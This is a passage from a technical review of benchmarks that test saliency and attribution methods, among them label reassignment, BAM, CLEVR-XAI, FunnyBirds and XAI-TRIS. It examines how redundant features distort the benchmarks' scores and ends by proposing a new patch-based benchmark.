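*F* must include every place where a change could appear in either class, because a missing watermark is as informative as a visible one. The score is a sum over the whole region, so it doesn't penalise a map for marking a single letter of the watermark if the network uses only that letter.

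Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five changes to the images, such as a watermark, blurring or a stripe of random pixels. Seventy networks reached an accuracy above 95 per cent, so nearly all the attribution should have been in the altered region. None of the five methods tested consistently put it there. The best was a gradient-based version of SHAP, which put an average of 69 per cent of the attribution in the altered region when that region covered 40 per cent of the image. A uniform map would have put 40 per cent there. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

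The team also raised *r* from 0.5 to 1, which gradually restores the redundancy. At *r* = 1, the species and the watermark each predict the label perfectly, so no single map is correct. The researchers therefore used Shapley values, which for a near-perfect network give the altered region at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit. That is all of it at *r* = 0.5, at least 70 per cent at 0.8 and at least half at 1, so the known answer becomes less precise as redundancy increases. Many maps still fell outside this range, and SHAP followed the expected trend only for watermarks.

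A text version tested selectors that choose words for a classifier. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. Most selectors found the articles almost perfectly. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, the selectors chose some of those too.

### Pasted objects and grids of pictures

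Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compare attributions between two networks, so they don't need to know the exact correct attribution for either one. Their dataset, BAM, consists of cut-out objects pasted into photographs of scenes, with 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten objects and ten scenes. One network learns to name the object and the other the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so seeing a dog doesn't help the second network identify the scene. A good method should therefore give the dog more attribution in the first network than in the second, and the difference is the method's score.

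Grad-CAM scored highest of the saliency methods. Guided backpropagation, which tied for first place in Connect Four, produced similar maps for both networks. In another test, Yang and Kim added to pictures a dog-like patch optimised to leave a network's output almost unchanged. Most methods highlighted the patch in over 80 per cent of the pictures, and only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient highlighted it much less often.

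A further experiment shows that planting a feature in the data does not guarantee that a network will rely on it. In one version of the data, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog's presence always indicated a bamboo forest. The network recognised 97 per cent of the forests with the dog and still recognised 78 per cent without it. For many of these pictures, a saliency map that assigned little importance to the dog could have been correct.

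Grid tests combine several photographs in one picture. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) placed four photographs in a two-by-two grid and measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25. In the ordinary version, the network processes the whole grid, so a dog in one corner can legitimately raise the score for a different breed in another. They therefore built a version called DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and gives it its own output, so attribution to any other photograph is certainly wrong.

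In DiFull, the bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one but can't affect the top-left one's output. This cleanly tests whether a map shows what the network used or merely where the picture contains similar information. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Gradient methods passed almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for them because the gradient through a missing connection is always zero. On the ordinary grid, their maps of the input were so noisy that they barely distinguished the four photographs.

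Grad-CAM also does better on ordinary grids partly because its task is easier. It normally explains only the last part of the network, whereas gradient methods explain all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to the final layer, the two did about equally well.

### Questions about one object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use questions to determine which part of a picture matters. Their computer-generated scenes contain three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network might have to answer "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about a scene with only one such sphere. The correct map for a scene changes with the question, so a method can't succeed by marking whatever looks like an object.

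A saliency map can be scored by its mass accuracy, which is the share of the attribution that lies on the target object, or by its rank accuracy. If the object has *K* pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that lie on it. Suppose the object has 1,000 pixels and the network needs only 200 of them. A faithful map that marks just those 200 has perfect mass accuracy, but its rank accuracy could be as low as 0.2. Mass accuracy is therefore the fairer measure when neighbouring pixels contain the same information.

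The table gives results for the simpler questions, which the network answered with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Large objects are those with more than 1,000 pixels, or about 6 per cent of the picture.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
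| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark. Integrated gradients would have scored only 0.27 with a black baseline image instead of an average-colour one.

A network might recognise a shape from its shadow, which lies outside the object. The team therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the network relied mainly on the target object.

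### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses generated pictures of cartoon-like birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of parts. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, and the network learns to give equal probability to every species that matches the remaining parts. The network is therefore trained on inputs such as a bird without a tail, just as PI-50 is trained on boards with hidden colours.

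One of the scores takes account of redundancy. Let *P* be the parts that an explanation marks, and let *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species. The score for one picture is the best match:

$$\max_i \frac{|P \cap P_i|}{|P_i|}$$

Suppose the tail and wings together are enough to identify a species, and so are the beak, eyes and feet. An explanation that marks either set scores 1, while one that marks only the tail and the beak scores 1/2. Marking every part would also score 1, so a second score penalises marking unimportant parts. A part counts as unimportant if removing it lowers the network's score for the species by less than 5 per cent. The two scores can conflict, because removing the tail alone may change little if the beak, eyes and feet are enough for the network. An explanation that marks the tail and wings could then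 get 1 on the first score but be penalised for the tail on the second.

In a test of 24 combinations of networks and methods, BagNet did best overall, and integrated gradients had the highest average among methods that work on any network. The order of the methods changed from one network to another. Every method was better at finding important parts than at ranking them by importance.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. They turn a bird's outline into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point along it. They define a part's true importance as the fall in the network's output when they remove that part alone. Like the test that deletes single patches from photographs, this definition assigns no importance to parts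 that can replace each other.

### Backgrounds that help without predicting anything

A suppressor variable has no relationship with the label by itself but helps a model interpret another feature. Suppose an object is dark (0) in one class and bright (1) in the other, and the lighting randomly adds 0 or 1 to every pixel. A background pixel shows only the lighting, so it cannot predict the class by itself. A pixel on the object can be 0, 1 or 2. The values 0 and 2 each occur in only one class, but 1 occurs in both, so a model that uses only this pixel is 75 per cent accurate. Subtracting the background pixel from the object pixel raises the accuracy to 100 per cent.

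If *v* is accuracy, the two pixels together raise it by 0.5 over guessing, and the Shapley value gives a quarter of this gain to the background. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) regards such credit as a mistake, because a doctor who sees the background highlighted might conclude that it is related to the disease. But the network uses the background, and a masker that hid it would harm the player. In Puli and colleagues' example, the coin that determines which other coin matters is also unrelated to the label by itself, and leaving it out was a fault. Whether a suppressor should get credit depends on whether the map is supposed to describe the disease or the network.

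XAI-TRIS consists of small pictures that contain a T-shaped block, an L-shaped block or both, on one of three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels around a block reveal the noise underneath it and become suppressors. In most cases, the 16 methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. When the blocks could appear anywhere and the noise was smoothed, nearly all the methods did worse than a simple edge detector that ignores the network.

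That result is a reason not to trust a map just because it traces an object neatly. It doesn't show that the edge detector explains the network better, since the benchmark counts attribution to suppressors as an error even when that attribution is faithful to the network. In the task with moving blocks, Clark and colleagues had to make the blocks very conspicuous before the networks could learn the task. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that conspicuous planted features, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, may make attribution methods look better than they are, and recommends using features that blend into the background.

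### Newer benchmarks

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse heatmaps. The paper assumes that a network trained on these pictures relies on the shapes. This assumption is reasonable if the drawings don't predict the class.

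The same assumption is a bigger problem in a benchmark for tabular data. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated three tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six affect the label. The correct attributions come from the formula that produced the labels. The paper's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient by a matrix that strengthens the directions in which gradients usually point across the training data and removes the weakest ones. The table shows how much attribution each method gave to the irrelevant features.

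| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

AGOP-IxG also had the best rank correlation with the correct attributions on all three tasks and ran at least 350 times faster than SHAP. But the labels contain random noise, and the paper reports that on the two harder tasks the network predicted every training label correctly but only about 85 per cent of the test labels. The network must have memorised some of the noise, possibly with the help of the irrelevant features. Some of the attribution counted as error may therefore be faithful to the network, and AGOP-IxG may score well partly because it filters out what the network wrongly learned.

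Katakam ran ROAR, which removes features and retrains the network, on two real datasets. The methods were nearly tied, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset. On census data, accuracy rose slightly after the first features were removed, which Katakam links to redundant features that can replace them.

Several models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features, so *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models whose important features are known. For example, a researcher who writes a model to read only the first of two identical inputs knows which one it uses. However, a handcrafted model may lack the properties of a large trained network that make explanations difficult.

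### How much redundancy the benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | Redundancy between separate parts |
|---|---|
| Label reassignment | Removed at *r* = 0.5 and varied up to one full extra copy at *r* = 1 |
| BAM | Removed between object and scene; varied indirectly in the experiment with dogs |
| Grid tests | Fixed: one photograph per class, or a second one that the network can't use |
| CLEVR-XAI, simple questions | Removed: only one object fits the question |
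| FunnyBirds and its extensions | Fixed by the choice of species |
| XAI-TRIS | Fixed for each task |
| Shapes on *Where's Waldo?* drawings | Removed, if the drawings don't predict the class |
| AGOP-IxG | Removed: no feature is a copy of another |

FunnyBirds contains a lot of unplanned redundancy. Its parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, but it has only 50 species. If the species are a random sample, the tail and wings alone identify about 40 per cent of them, which makes the other three parts redundant for those species.

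The tasks in XAI-TRIS differ in redundancy as well as linearity. In the linear task, a T appears in one corner or an L in the opposite corner, so either corner alone reveals the class, apart from the noise. In a nonlinear task, both blocks are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match, so the network needs both. A method's score could differ between these tasks because of either redundancy or nonlinearity, and the benchmark can't separate the two causes. Only label reassignment changes redundancy while keeping the task the same, and it tests no more than two copies.

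### Do the results carry over to photographs?

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that a method may behave differently on natural images. Hesse and colleagues accept that their birds don't represent all real-world challenges and recommend additional tests on photographs. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too, so it shouldn't be trusted on images whose important features are unknown.

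The reply is convincing only if the artificial test is easier in every respect that matters. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods on CLEVR-XAI, where many of the targets are tiny, and one of the best on BAM, where each object is a third to half the size of the scene. Its failure on CLEVR-XAI is a good reason to avoid it for small lesions, but not for large objects. Guided backpropagation's failure on BAM is more general, because a map that barely changes when the network's task changes can't reveal much about the network on any kind of picture.

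Some direct evidence also suggests that results carry over to photographs. When Hesse and colleagues later deleted single patches from ImageNet images, BagNet again came first, and a version of integrated gradients was again the best of the methods that work on any network. But both studies include a test that removes one part at a time, and that shared approach may explain some of the agreement.

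The gap is smallest when developers plant a feature in their own data. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that is certain to use a known artefact and checking that the chosen method finds it before explaining the real network. Failing this test is strong evidence against the method for that purpose, but passing it shows only that the method can find this artefact when nothing else predicts the label, which is rarely true of a photograph.

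### A benchmark with a variable number of copies

To test saliency methods on redundant images, a benchmark should let researchers choose how many copies of each important feature an image contains. They could divide ordinary photographs into 196 patches each, then paste *m* red and *n* blue striped patches at random positions. One coin toss per photograph would decide whether the stripes on all its red patches tilt left or right, and a second would decide the tilt for the blue patches. The two tilts together would define one of four classes, which neither the original photograph nor the positions of the patches would predict. Making the stripes faint and adding green patches with random tilts would prevent a method from succeeding just by marking whatever stands out.

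The player should be a vision transformer that ignores hidden patches and has trained on random masks of every size. The masks would often leave only one or two copies visible, so the player would have to learn to use any of them. The organisers can verify this by showing each copy alone and checking whether the player identifies its tilt. In a second version, they could cut the connections to some of the copies, as in DiFull, and require a saliency map to give those copies no credit.

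A masker then shows the *k* highest-scoring patches, *T*<sub>k</sub>, and gets credit for the set instead of for each patch:

$$C_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl([T_k \text{ contains a red patch}] + [T_k \text{ contains a blue patch}]\bigr)$$

This is the best-match score from FunnyBirds, with a limit on the number of patches instead of a penalty for marking too many. The table gives the expected credit for two visible patches, assuming each method works perfectly and ties are broken at random. The number of tilts the player knows is *v*.

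| Ranking | 1 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 10 blue | 2 red, 10 blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing step by step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Value of each patch alone | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Effect of removing each patch alone | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Without redundancy, the first four rankings are all perfect, so a benchmark that removes redundancy can't be used to compare them. With two red and ten blue patches, the Shapley ranking shows both red patches, and ranking patches by removing them one at a time is no better than choosing at random.

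For a second score, the masker should hide as many patches as there are copies in total and get credit for each tilt the player can no longer recognise. Shapley values score perfectly on this test because they rank all 12 copies above everything else. Choosing step by step scores badly because the remaining copies add nothing after the first two choices, so their order is arbitrary. The organisers should report the two scores separately, because an average would conceal that the methods' ranking reverses between them.

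Organisers could also use the same pictures to find how many copies of the signal make a contest fail. They would increase the number of copies, keep the share of hidden patches fixed and record when the gap between good and random masks can no longer be distinguished from noise. The CIFAR-10 results discussed earlier resembled a signal with about 13 copies. If the gap has already vanished at 13, a contest on similar photographs would have to hide more of each picture.
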